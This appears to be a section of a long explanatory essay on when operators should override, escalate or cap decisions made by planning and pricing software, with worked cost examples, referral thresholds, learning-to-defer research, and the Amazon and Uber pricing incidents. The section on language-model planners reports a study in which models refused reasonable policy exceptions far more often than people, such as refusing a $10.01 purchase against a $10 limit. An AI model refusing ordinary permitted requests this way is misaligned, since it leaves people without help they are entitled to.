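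The criticism applies much less to people who review the whole plan. A reviewer at head office can count the 300 late shifts, and someone reviewing both employment offices can see that women already have half the training places. These reviewers can also look for the cause. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin et al., 2024) presents a method for testing whether a lending model discriminates and identifying the variables responsible. A similar test on the rosters might trace the pattern to the rule about recent recruits, and the company could then change that rule in every store at once.

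This review has to cover decisions after overrides. Suppose the software shares 100 late shifts equally between groups A and B, and managers then reassign 20 of them. They move 15 from employees in group A to employees in group B, and 5 the other way, which leaves group A with 40 and group B with 60. Each change may have had a plausible reason, and a test of the software alone would show nothing wrong. But if the managers' reasons were unrelated to group, a split at least this uneven would occur only about one time in 24. For this reason, Gaudeul and colleagues recommend auditing decisions after people have intervened. They also recommend asking operators to justify their overrides.

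Reviewers of the whole plan also miss some problems. They may have no data on which groups people belong to, and they can compare only the groups they think of. They are also unlikely to know that one employee is caring for a sick parent, or that a child would have to wait for the bus beside a dangerous road. The software may not have these facts either, or may not use them. The operator is often the only person who can act on them.

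Overrides on grounds of fairness therefore make most sense when the harm is visible in the case itself and the operator knows who will be worse off after the change. The planner who sends 6 trays to the village can see the harm, and she knows that the city stores will lose only a small part of their supply. She should be willing to do the same for any other store in the same position. If a manager spares one employee the Sunday opening shift but leaves three others with the same seven-hour gap, she may be protecting a friend, or the only person who complained. If many managers keep correcting the same gap, the company can add a minimum rest period to the software's constraints, which would also protect employees whose managers never noticed it.

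## Escalation: which decisions to refer, and to whom

The planner who sent 6 trays to the village thought she had a better plan than the software. Operators often doubt the software's plan without having an alternative, and escalation lets them pass the decision to someone who may know better. But each referral takes up the reviewer's time, and the reviewer may turn a good plan into a bad one.

### Three routes

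Software can refer a decision to an operator, usually because the case is unusual or a target is at risk. A planner responsible for 5,000 default decisions a day might have time to read only 50, and the software picks them out. It can also combine signs that a person would dismiss individually. In the stockout case from Supply Chain Management Review, orders were running slightly above plan, a competitor seemed to be out of stock, and there were hints of an unplanned promotion. None of these alone would normally have led to action, but together they put the chance of missing the service target above 80%. Referral by software fails when a problem doesn't appear in the software's data. If nobody has entered a road closure, the software will treat the day's deliveries as routine.

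An operator can refer a decision because someone else knows more or because the operator lacks the authority to make it. A dispatcher may ask a customs specialist how to get a parcel released, but the specialist cannot authorise £2,000 for another flight. For that she must ask her manager, who may know nothing about customs.

People affected by a plan can also ask for a review, and some laws entitle them to one. They often know about harm that neither the software nor the operator can detect, so a complaint is evidence that the plan is wrong. If 100 of 10,000 delivery plans are wrong, and people complain about 30% of the wrong plans and 2% of the good ones, there will be 30 justified complaints and 198 unjustified ones. Most complaints are mistaken, yet a plan that draws one has a 13% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% for plans in general. The absence of complaints is much weaker evidence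 that a plan is right, because people may not know they have been left out, as with elderly people who have never heard of the council's meal service.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a plan is wrong. If it is wrong, the reviewer fixes it with probability r, which avoids a loss of L. On average, then, a referral gains p × r × L. If the plan is good, the reviewer spoils it with probability q, at a cost of K, so the referral also loses (1 − p) × q × K on average. The review itself costs c. A referral is worthwhile if

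p·r·L − (1 − p)·q·K > c

Collecting the terms in p gives the lowest chance of error that justifies a review:

p > (c + q·K) ÷ (r·L + q·K)

Suppose a wrong delivery plan costs the company $5,000, and a review costs $30. The reviewer fixes 60% of wrong plans but spoils 5% of good ones, at $1,000 each. Referring a plan is then worthwhile if the probability that it's wrong is above 80 ÷ 3,050, or 2.6%, so a dispatcher who is 97% sure that a plan is fine should still refer it.

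Of the $80 in the numerator, $50 is the expected damage from the reviewer spoiling a good plan. If reviews cost nothing, the threshold would drop only to 1.6%. If the reviewer spoiled 1% of good plans instead of 5%, it would drop to 1.3%. In this example, a company gains more from reviewers who spoil fewer good plans than from cheaper reviews.

c should also include the cost of delay. If holding the lorries while the reviewer decides costs another $200, the threshold rises to 9.2%. The referral has no effect if the lorries leave before she answers.

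A wrong plan can also harm people outside the company, for example by sending heavy lorries past a school. If that harm amounts to $10,000, counting it raises L to $15,000 and lowers the threshold to 0.9%. Reviewing a plan with a 1.5% chance of being wrong then gains $56 on average, whereas it loses $34 if the company counts only its own money. A company that sets its referral threshold by profit alone will therefore leave some plans unreviewed that are worth reviewing once harm to outsiders is counted.

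The rule simplifies a good deal by treating plans as either right or wrong and by assuming that the company knows six numbers, most of which it can only estimate. Its practical use is to show which of these numbers matter most in a particular case.

### The reject option and learning to defer

Engineers worked out a simpler version of this rule for machines that read characters. Chow (1957) looked for the best recognition system by assigning weights to correct answers, errors and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for rejecting cases and how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more of them.

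*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for yes-or-no questions. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c, the machine should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and otherwise reject the case. Suppose software predicts whether a shop will run out of milk, and the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error. If the software puts the chance of running out at 90%, it should answer yes, because it has only a 10% chance of being wrong. If it puts the chance at 60%, it should pass the question on.

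Chow's rule is the referral rule with a perfect reviewer (r = 1 and q = 0). The condition for referral becomes p·L > c, so apart from the money involved, the decision to refer a case depends only on how likely the machine is to be wrong.

Real reviewers have weaknesses of their own. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of software that checks for skin cancer and often misses melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule it should pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor misses them even more often, the software should decide despite its uncertainty. They propose "learning to defer", which trains the software to minimise the errors of the whole arrangement:

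total loss = Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × software's loss on case i + sᵢ × reviewer's loss on case i]

Here sᵢ is 1 if the software passes case i to the reviewer and 0 if it decides the case itself. Madras and colleagues prove that if the reviewer's loss is the same in every case, learning to defer is equivalent to the older method with a fixed penalty for each rejection. Learning to defer lets r and q in the referral rule vary from case to case.

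This also affects fairness. If a reviewer is more biased against a group than the software is, the software should refer fewer of that group's cases to that reviewer. In simulations with biased and inconsistent reviewers, Madras and colleagues found that referring cases this way made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both. They simulated the reviewers because data on real ones were hard to obtain. In hiring experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals favoured applicants of their own nationality, which suggests that real reviewers can be biased too.

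A company needs records of its reviewers' past decisions to use such a method. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that methods for teams usually require every reviewer's opinion on every past case, which few companies have. Their method needs only one reviewer's decision per case. It can also weight errors differently, so that blocking an honest customer need not count the same as missing a fraud.

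One practical objection to training the software and the referral rule together is that, in some versions of this approach, the software is not penalized for errors on cases it refers, so it is not trained to handle them well. If half the reviewers are away one week, the software has to decide the cases it handles worst.

### More cases than reviewers can read

The rule so far applies to one plan at a time, but there may be more worthwhile referrals than anyone has time to review. Suppose a reviewer has time to review two of the four decisions in this table. As before, she spoils 5% of good plans at a cost of $1,000 each, and a review costs $30.

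| Decision | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Share of errors she fixes | Net gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing for a new festival | 60% | $2,000 | 10% | $70 |
| Bread order for one shop | 40% | $500 | 60% | $60 |
| Transfer between warehouses | 10% | $5,000 | 60% | $225 |
| Delivery of medical supplies | 5% | $20,000 | 60% | $523 |

If the software refers the decisions most likely to be wrong, the reviewer gets the festival and the bread, and her review gains $130. The gain is small because she can do little to improve the festival plan and the bread is cheap. Nobody knows how many people will come to a new festival. If she reviews the medical supplies and the transfer instead, the gain is $748.

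A company can get the same result by adding a charge for scarce time to the cost of each review. Economists call this charge a shadow price. Any charge between $70 and $225 selects the right two decisions here. With a charge of $100, the threshold for the delivery plan in the earlier example rises from 2.6% to 5.9%.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that when each person or program must handle a fixed share of the cases, the best policy always assigns each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy on it after subtracting their shadow price. So even a reviewer who is more accurate than the software on every case should get only the cases where her advantage is greatest.

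Nobody knows the right shadow price in advance, so Wu and colleagues adjust it with a running counter. For a reviewer who should handle 10% of cases, the counter rises by 0.9 for each case she receives and falls by 0.1 for each case she doesn't, but never below zero. The higher the counter, the greater her advantage has to be before she gets another case. This keeps her workload on target in the long run, but she may still get more cases on a Friday afternoon than she has time for. The method also learns who is good at what by comparing predictions with the correct answers, but a company never finds out some of those answers, such as how much more a shop could have sold if it hadn't run out of stock.

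Alves and colleagues set each reviewer's limit when assigning cases, so the limit can change with holidays and shifts. In simulated reviews of possible bank fraud with teams of nine artificial analysts, their method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. Real analysts may be harder to predict than artificial ones. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software.

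The choice of which cases to refer can also affect how well people review them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, with one rare category that made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods referred 10% of all the X-rays, they referred 38% to 48% of those in the rare category. A reviewer therefore receives a much higher proportion of rare cases than the software does.

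They then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into two types. People who got mostly one type made more mistakes on that type than people who got an even mix. Pesenti and colleagues suspect an effect seen in multiple-choice exams, where students who have answered B several times in a row start to doubt themselves and change a correct answer. The evidence for this explanation is exploratory. If it is right, a planner whose software refers only orders that are too large might start approving some of them because she thinks they can't all be wrong. Telling her what mix to expect could help. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses a further problem, that reviewers' skill can change over time.

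### Hierarchies that pass hard cases upwards

Companies had to decide which problems to refer, and to whom, long before they had planning software. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) describes production workers who learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to match each problem with someone who can solve it. If everyone knew who could solve a problem, it could go straight to that person instead of up through a hierarchy.

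Rarely needed knowledge belongs with specialists because they use it more often. Suppose one decision in 1,000 involves a particular customs rule. A planner who makes 200 decisions a week needs the rule about once every five weeks and may forget it in between. A specialist who serves 50 such planners needs it about ten times a week.

Training planners also frees their superiors' time. Suppose each planner meets 40 problems a day, solves 90% of them and refers the other 4 to a senior planner. If each referral takes her 15 minutes, she can support 8 planners in an eight-hour day. If the planners learn to solve 95%, she can support 16.

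Automating easy problems can reduce the planners' work without reducing the senior planner's. Suppose a senior planner supports 8 planners, each of whom gets 40 problems and passes on the 4 she can't solve. If software takes over the easiest 30, each planner still passes on 4 of the remaining 10. If the company then gives her a territory four times as large to fill her day, she again has 40 problems but passes on 16, so the senior planner can support only 2 planners. Those 2 cover the same territory as the original 8, and the senior planner still gets 32 problems. In practice, the hard problems will probably take longer too, and planners who no longer see easy cases may lose skill.

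*Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, reports that early empirical work has confirmed many of the main implications of models like this one. However, planning software may weaken one of the models' assumptions. If the software can classify a late parcel as a customs problem, it can send the case directly to the customs specialist, bypassing the planner's manager.

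### Superiors who know less than the operator

A superior may be worse placed to decide than the operator. The dispatcher has just spoken to a driver at the closed road, while her manager is in an office 200 miles away with last week's figures. Suppose the manager would fix only 20% of the dispatcher's errors and would spoil 30% of her good decisions. With the other numbers from the delivery example unchanged, the dispatcher should refer a decision only if she thinks it has at least a 25% chance of being wrong. Here p is the chance that her own decision is wrong, because her decision takes effect if she doesn't refer it.

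Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) summarises their argument as a distinction between decision rights on paper and control in practice. A manager who approves whatever the dispatcher proposes adds only a signature and a delay, while one who rejects a proposal may be overruling someone who knows better.

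Wouter Dessein, another economist cited by Park, argues that delegation is efficient only when the two people's aims are close enough. A manager who trusts the dispatcher to want what the company wants should let her handle road closures. He has more reason to keep the decision if she tends to protect her favourite drivers, although he will then make it with less information.

When an operator knows the facts but only her manager has the authority to decide, she can send him the facts along with the question. A message such as "The bridge is shut until six, and I recommend cancelling the two northern rounds" is easier to judge than a red flag beside a route. The manager can then decide whether the company can accept two missed rounds, which he may know more about than she does.

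The same applies to disputes over fairness. A regional planner who is unsure about sending 6 trays to the village needs to know whether the company is willing to give up £36 to keep a village shop supplied. A better forecast won't settle that, so someone responsible for the policy should tell her. For one Saturday, the question is hardly worth a director's time. But if the company has 40 such shops and the same shortage every week, the answer affects about £75,000 of profit a year. Referring the question once and recording the answer takes much less time than referring each order.

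### Doubtful probabilities and harms without a price

The referral rule depends on p, which nobody observes directly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which are usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimates are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. If a planning department finds that its software is overconfident about new products, it could refer decisions about them at a lower estimated chance of error than decisions about old ones.

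However, the operator doesn't need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that once a probability is clearly on one side of the threshold, its precise value makes no difference. With a threshold of 2.6%, the dispatcher only has to judge whether more than about one in 38 plans like this one would go wrong.

She can also use an average when she is unsure which of two estimates is right. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 6%, the average is 3.25%, and she should refer the plan. Averaging works because the expected gain rises in a straight line with p, as long as the other quantities in the rule don't depend on which estimate is right.

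The bigger danger is a plan that the software wrongly treats as safe. A company can look for such plans by checking a random sample of those that nobody referred. If it checks 200 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That is below the 2.6% threshold, so the company's own losses don't justify reviewing these plans, but it is above the 0.9% threshold that includes harm to outsiders. To rule out an error rate above 0.9%, the company would need to check about 340 plans and find no errors.

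Harm to outsiders is also the hardest quantity to price. The company may be unable to say what keeping lorries away from a school is worth, but it can calculate the minimum value that would justify a review. For a plan with a 1% chance of being wrong, a review is worthwhile if L is more than $13,250. The company's own loss accounts for $5,000 of that, so managers only have to decide whether preventing the harm is worth more than $8,250, which is easier than putting an exact value on it.

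Some people will reject even this comparison, for instance when a mistake could kill someone. The company can then send every plan of that kind to a person, whatever the software's estimate of p. Reviewers will spend time on many plans that turn out to be fine, so this suits only a short list of serious harms. A longer list would leave them less time for each plan.

### Planners built on language models

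A conventional planning system applies constraints set by programmers. Some newer systems also use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer requests in ordinary English. In the design described in Supply Chain Management Review, planners type what they want, and the model translates this into settings, runs the forecasting and optimisation software and summarises the results.

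Such a model may also have to apply rules written in prose, which never cover everything. For example, the rule may be to deliver only within ten miles, and a customer may live 16 metres beyond the limit. The model could grant an exception, refuse it or refer the case to a person. To refer the right cases, it has to recognise when a rule may not fit.

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) compared 13 language models with 303 people in the United States, using ten situations, each with a policy and six degrees of violation. In one, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. About 73% of people would have accepted the return, while the models refused it the vast majority of the time.

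People's answers also depended on how serious the violation was. About 60% approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 91% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models mostly refused both. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of situation and severity. Google's models were the most flexible, but people still refused less often in 48 of the 60.

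Asking the models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference. In one situation, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has set a $10 limit, but the flour costs $10.01. OpenAI's GPT-4o still refused to buy it when told to judge by consequences, on the grounds that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Prompting a smaller OpenAI model to reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45 percentage points to 41.

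Further training on people's answers worked better. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

| Further training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations from a different situation | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o needed only 50 explanations for each situation, and explanations helped it much more than bare answers did. Gemini did slightly better with bare answers. Both models applied what they had learned to situations outside their training. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested whether the models had merely learned to answer yes more often and concluded that they had not. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the explanations operators write when they override a plan, since these could serve as training material.

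The experiment allowed only yes or no answers, so it can't show whether a model that refused to take back the torn shirt would have referred the decision to a manager if it could. The majority's answer also isn't always right. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better when an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many other people. One example is a limit on drivers' hours, which a company would do better to build into the optimisation software as a constraint than to leave to a language model's interpretation. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

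Referring every exception would not solve the problem either, because a review costs $30, which is too much to spend on a delivery 16 metres outside the area. The company could let the model grant exceptions below a certain size and refer larger ones, but someone would have to choose that size in advance.

### Advice that hardly changes

A language model's advice also reflects its vendor's choices. Vendors train their models towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. Park tested how alignment affects advice on 20 business dilemmas. In one dilemma, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. The company can continue production and monitor the levels, or halt production until it finds the source.

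Each dilemma had one option that fitted the vendors' published values, as halting production does here, and another that favoured profit or efficiency. Park put each dilemma to the models 50 times in neutral terms, then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. He counted how often a model that had favoured the first option switched to the second.

| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured the vendors' values | Switches under pressure |
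|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

Park explains the pattern with a limit on how far prompts can move a model from its neutral behaviour. He measures the distance with a standard statistic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model favours one option in a share b of its neutral answers, the distance to an even split is

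½ ln[1 ÷ (4b(1 − b))]

This distance is 0.51 when b is 90% and 1.61 when b is 99%, so reversing the advice requires about three times as large a shift at 99%. If the vendor's limit is smaller than the distance, no prompt will reverse the advice.

This rigidity may be useful to a company in the contaminated factory case, where a manager should not get a recommendation to keep producing just by saying that bankruptcy is near. It is a drawback if halting production would leave hospitals without a product they need. The comparison between the two versions of Llama has two weaknesses. Before alignment, the model's answers were split almost evenly in many dilemmas, so a small shift could change the majority. The training between the two versions also taught the model to follow instructions, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of alignment.

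The two vendors' models differed most in dilemmas about the welfare of third parties. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini switched to the profitable option in 7 of 9 of these tests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 1 of 9. Neither switched in any test about physical safety or honesty. A company that relies on its language model to detect harm to outsiders might therefore get much less protection after changing vendor, even if nothing else in its planning changed.

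These results also matter for estimating p. A company might ask a model the same question several times and refer the case only if the answers differ. In Park's neutral tests, each of the two commercial models gave the same answer all 50 times in every dilemma, so the company would have referred none of them. The answers agreed because of how the vendors had trained the models, so the agreement didn't show that the answers suited the company. For contested decisions, the subject of the case is a safer basis for referral than the model's apparent certainty. Park recommends testing a model on such cases before giving it authority and repeating the tests after every update.

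In a second study, Park asked both versions of Llama to rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as where to cut costs. Before alignment, Llama ranked shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. Afterwards, it ranked shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%. The weights it gave the five groups were almost as far from equal as before, so alignment had replaced one set of priorities with another. A company that lets a language model share out 300 trays among its stores should find out whose interests the model tends to put first, and make sure a person sees the plans where the company would choose differently.

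## Restraint: limits on what a system may decide

A planner who has time to read only 50 of a day's 5,000 orders can't override or escalate the system's decisions on the rest. A limit set in advance covers all 5,000 and takes almost no work per order, but whoever sets it knows nothing about the particular cases it will affect.

### Five kinds of restraint

Suppose a fault multiplies the strawberry order by ten, so the software generates an order for 110 trays instead of 11. The shop can sell 120 punnets, or 10 trays, and it ordered 10 trays last Saturday. Without a restraint, the shop would throw away 1,200 punnets, which cost it £1,200. The table shows what each kind of restraint would do.

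| Restraint | Example | Trays delivered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on values | No order above 20 trays | 20 | £120 |
| Cap on the rate of change | No order more than 50% above last Saturday's | 15 | £60 |
| Required approval | A planner must approve any order above 20 trays | Depends on her answer | £0 if she corrects it, £240 if she doesn't reply |
| Pause | Automatic orders stop | 0 | £240 in lost profit |
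| Fallback plan | The shop repeats last Saturday's order | 10 | £0 |

The pause costs twice as much as the cap on values, but it makes sense when any order would be worse than none, as in a contamination scare. The fallback does best in this comparison, but somebody has to test and store it beforehand, and a fallback such as last Saturday's order would be a poor plan for a bank holiday.

A cap can also hide the fault that triggers it. If nobody knows that the software calculated an order of 110 trays, the shop may receive 20 every week and its staff may blame the forecast. An alert to the planner solves this. If one order in 200 exceeds its cap, she gets 25 alerts a day, which she has time to read.

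Tight caps also restrict good orders. The order of 14 trays for the school fair passes both caps in the table, but the cap on the rate of change would cut an order of 18 trays for a bigger event to 15. Chen and colleagues found that human bounds rarely improve an algorithm with plenty of good data, which is a reason to set such limits loosely, so that they apply mainly when something has broken.

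Some companies restrict the direction of a change as well as its size. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca explain that during Zara's clearance sales, prices cannot rise again after a markdown. A manager who cuts a price too far in the first week therefore can't raise it in the second. Tops that cost €19.95 in the regular season may come down to the price of those that had cost €14.95, but not below it.

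### A $23 million textbook and a penny sale

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked their prices for over a week, and *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), in the AI Incident Database, reproduces his post describing the pattern. Once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and some hours later the second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's.

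Either rule could make sense by itself. The first seller apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that the second did not own the book and would have to buy the first seller's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. But together the two rules multiplied the price each day by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The second seller's price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the second followed with a cut to $134.97.

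A cap on the rate of change gives little protection against an error that builds up slowly. At 27% a day, a price takes about 51 days to climb from $134.97 to the peak. A $500 cap would have stopped it on the sixth day. A rule against increases of more than 50% a day would never have applied, and even a 10% daily limit would have let the price pass $17,000 by day 51.

Sudden errors are different because they can happen too fast for anyone to review. Between seven and eight in the evening on 12 December 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, software that adjusts sellers' prices to keep them competitive, cut the price of some items on Amazon's British site to as little as 1p. According to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), the video games retailer Go2Games shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods for which customers had paid £146.59. Digital Trends reports that another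 seller, Martin Le Corre, had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour, which is an average of one every 2.25 seconds.

Smith (2014), writing in Fortune, attributes the collapse to a self-reinforcing loop, but Channel 4 News reported three days afterwards that the cause was still unclear. Whatever the cause, Go2Games would have lost far less with a price floor that stopped any item from selling below what the seller had paid for it or falling by more than 20% in an hour. A programmer can write that rule without knowing in advance how the software will fail.

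RepricerExpress had kept the original prices sellers gave it, so it could recover by falling back on them. Shortly after eleven that night, it told sellers it was restoring those prices. Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders.

The textbook's price could rise for weeks because nobody would pay millions for it, while the penny prices attracted buyers at once. A price that is too low is therefore the greater risk for a seller, who may not bother to set an upper limit. Customers who can't do without the product need that limit more than the seller does.

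### Surge pricing in an emergency

In both Amazon failures, the sellers wanted to correct the prices, but a public authority may also want to restrain software that is working as its owner intended. Uber's software, for example, multiplies the standard fare when riders outnumber nearby drivers, which the company calls surge pricing. Snyder (2014) recalls in *Emergency in New York?* that critics accused Uber of price gouging, or exploiting a shortage, when fares rose dramatically during Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

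The usual defence of surge pricing is that a higher fare brings out more drivers and leaves the available cars to the people who value them most. The second part of this argument measures value by what people will pay, which depends on their wealth as well as their need. Suppose a hospital cleaner can pay only $30 to reach her night shift, and someone else will pay $80 to get to a dinner. At a fare of $60, the diner gets the car. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) points out that passengers who can't afford the surge have to find another way to travel.

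A cap would not put the cleaner first either. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2020) notes that when drivers are scarce and fares are uniform, the cars go to whoever happens to be near one. Either the cleaner or the diner could then get the ride.

Another objection is that Uber profits from people who have no choice. In response, Uber waived its fees on surge trips after Hurricane Sandy, and in 2014 it promised to donate its 20% commission on such trips during disasters to the American Red Cross. This removes some of the profit from the emergency, but the cleaner still can't afford the fare.

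For most of the day after Hurricane Sandy, Uber also paid drivers twice the fare while charging riders the normal one. *Hurricane Sandy / Pricing Update* (Casabian, 2012), a post on the company's blog, reports that the number of cars tripled and that the extra pay cost more than $100,000 in a single day. Uber then brought back surge pricing because it could not afford to continue.

These are the company's own figures, published to justify an unpopular decision. If they are right, higher pay brings out drivers in a disaster, but riders don't have to fund it. A city could pay the bonus instead, though it would still have to ration the cars because normal fares don't reduce demand for rides.

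### Evidence for and against a cap

Hall, Kendrick and Nosko's *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* compares two busy nights in New York, including one when a software fault stopped surge pricing. On the other night, after a sold-out concert in March 2015, the number of people opening the app near the venue rose to four times its normal level. Fares rose to as much as 1.8 times the standard rate, up to twice as many drivers were nearby, and riders waited 2.6 minutes on average.

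On New Year's Eve a few months earlier, surge pricing had failed across the city for 26 minutes, and fares fell from 2.7 times the standard rate back to standard. Waits reached 8 minutes and 25% of requests went unfulfilled, according to the abstract of the paper by Hall and colleagues. The body of the paper says that most riders did not get a ride, which is hard to reconcile with the 25% figure.

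Two of the three authors worked for Uber, and they accept they cannot prove that surge pricing brought the extra drivers to the concert. The fault also stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working on New Year's Eve. The outage is therefore good evidence that too many people request cars at the standard fare, but weak evidence about how drivers respond.

The best evidence on who gains from surge pricing comes from ordinary weeks. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) models the market using data on about half a million Uber trips in central Houston in March and April 2017, when Uber had no competitor there. Compared with a single fare level set by Uber, surge pricing made riders better off by 3.57% of gross revenue, while drivers lost 0.98% of gross revenue and Uber's current profits fell by 0.50% of it. Riders at all income levels gained, while drivers who worked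 long hours lost most, especially women.

This is evidence that surge pricing does not always harm poorer riders. But part of the gain arises because a company without surge pricing sets a higher fare all the time to avoid running short of drivers at busy times. It has much less reason to do that if a cap applies on only a few days a year. Castillo's result is therefore a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against an emergency cap. Honolulu, New Delhi and Singapore have banned or capped surge pricing, and DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, replaced it with queues.

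Studies of other goods find some harm from price limits in emergencies. Beatty, Lade and Shimshack (2021), in *Hurricanes and Gasoline Price Gouging*, examined more than 4.7 million daily petrol station prices. They found no evidence of widespread gouging around hurricanes, but they found signs of the shortages that theory predicts when prices can't move freely. Chakraborti and Roberts, in *How Price-Gouging Regulation Undermined COVID-19 Mitigation*, conclude that price limits increased social contact early in the pandemic and may have spread the virus. If so, limits meant to protect customers also harmed people who weren't buying anything. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, published their summary, though the full study appeared in the journal Public Choice.

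Dinerstein, Lucas and colleagues count 38 American states with laws against price gouging, and say the debate about these laws has rested almost entirely on qualitative reasoning. For ride-hailing, the effect of a fare cap in a disaster depends largely on how many more drivers come out when fares rise. Suppose 1,000 people want to leave a flooded district, and drivers can carry 300 of them at the normal fare. If doubling the fare brings out enough drivers to carry 600, capping it at the normal level leaves 300 more people behind. If the roads are so bad that doubling the fare adds capacity for only 10 more people, those 10 get out, but the other 300 riders pay twice as much for a ride they could have had at the normal fare.

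Researchers would also need to know who gets the rides, why they are travelling, and what happens to people who don't get one. Even with that information, people may disagree about whether helping 300 more people leave justifies a method that favours the rich. The case for the higher fare is much weaker if it helps only 10 more people leave.

### How high to set the cap

In July 2014 Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to limit fares during "abnormal disruptions of the market". The three-year agreement applied a law passed in the late 1970s, when heating oil prices were climbing (Vaughan, *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*). Uber announced a similar policy for the whole country. It would base each city's cap on prices from the previous two months, excluding the three most expensive non-emergency days (Uber, *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support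 Cities and Citizens During Disasters*).

If the highest multipliers on the four most expensive days were 4.2, 4.0, 3.8 and 3.5, the cap would be 3.5. Nobody has to argue about a fair price while a storm approaches, and the company can't raise the limit. But the formula is based on Uber's recent prices, which may have little to do with what people can afford in an emergency.

During a snowstorm in New York in January 2016, fares for the cheaper UberX service were capped at 3.5 times the normal rate, Digital Trends reports. This cap was higher than the 2.7 multiplier in force just before the New Year's Eve outage, so it would not have changed fares at that moment. Evidence about removing surge pricing completely is therefore of little use for judging such a loose cap. In the January 2015 blizzard, Uber's competitor Lyft chose a stricter limit of twice the usual price, according to Fortune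 (2015).

Uber's formula could help researchers measure the effect of a cap. Two similar cities hit by the same storm may have different caps because one happened to host several large concerts in the previous two months. If the storm raises demand enough for both caps to apply, comparing the cities would show how many more drivers and completed trips the higher fare brings.

A cap may also fail to stop drivers who create a shortage on purpose. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) finds that dynamic pricing gives drivers a general incentive to do this. For example, ten drivers at an airport could switch off their apps together, wait for the fare to double, and switch them on again. A cap of 1.5 times the normal fare would reduce their gain but not eliminate it. The paper concludes that limiting the surge is not an effective response and could make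 the problem worse where demand is very sensitive to price. It suggests more public transport instead.

### Limits that outlast the emergency

The 2016 snow cap began at eight on Saturday morning and was to end when the mayor declared the snow emergency over. Most of the American states that introduced price limits in the pandemic kept them in force for two years, and some for almost three, according to the law firm Proskauer. It argues that businesses can live with a freeze of a month or two but not one that lasts for years. Proskauer advises businesses on these laws, so its view is hardly neutral, but simple arithmetic supports part of it.

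Suppose a shop buys a box of masks for $8 and sells it for $10 when the emergency begins. The law allows an increase of 10%, so the shop can charge at most $11, even if its costs rise. If the wholesale price goes up by 1.5% a month, the shop still makes a profit after a year, though a smaller one than before. From the 22nd month, it loses money on every box and has a reason to stop selling them, so the same limit that kept masks affordable in the first months now keeps them off the shelf.

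Officials can easily let an old price limit stand. If a governor lifts the limit and prices jump, voters will blame the governor, but few people will trace an empty shelf to a two-year-old limit. An expiry date forces someone to reconsider the limit even when nobody is complaining.

### Fixed rules and judgement

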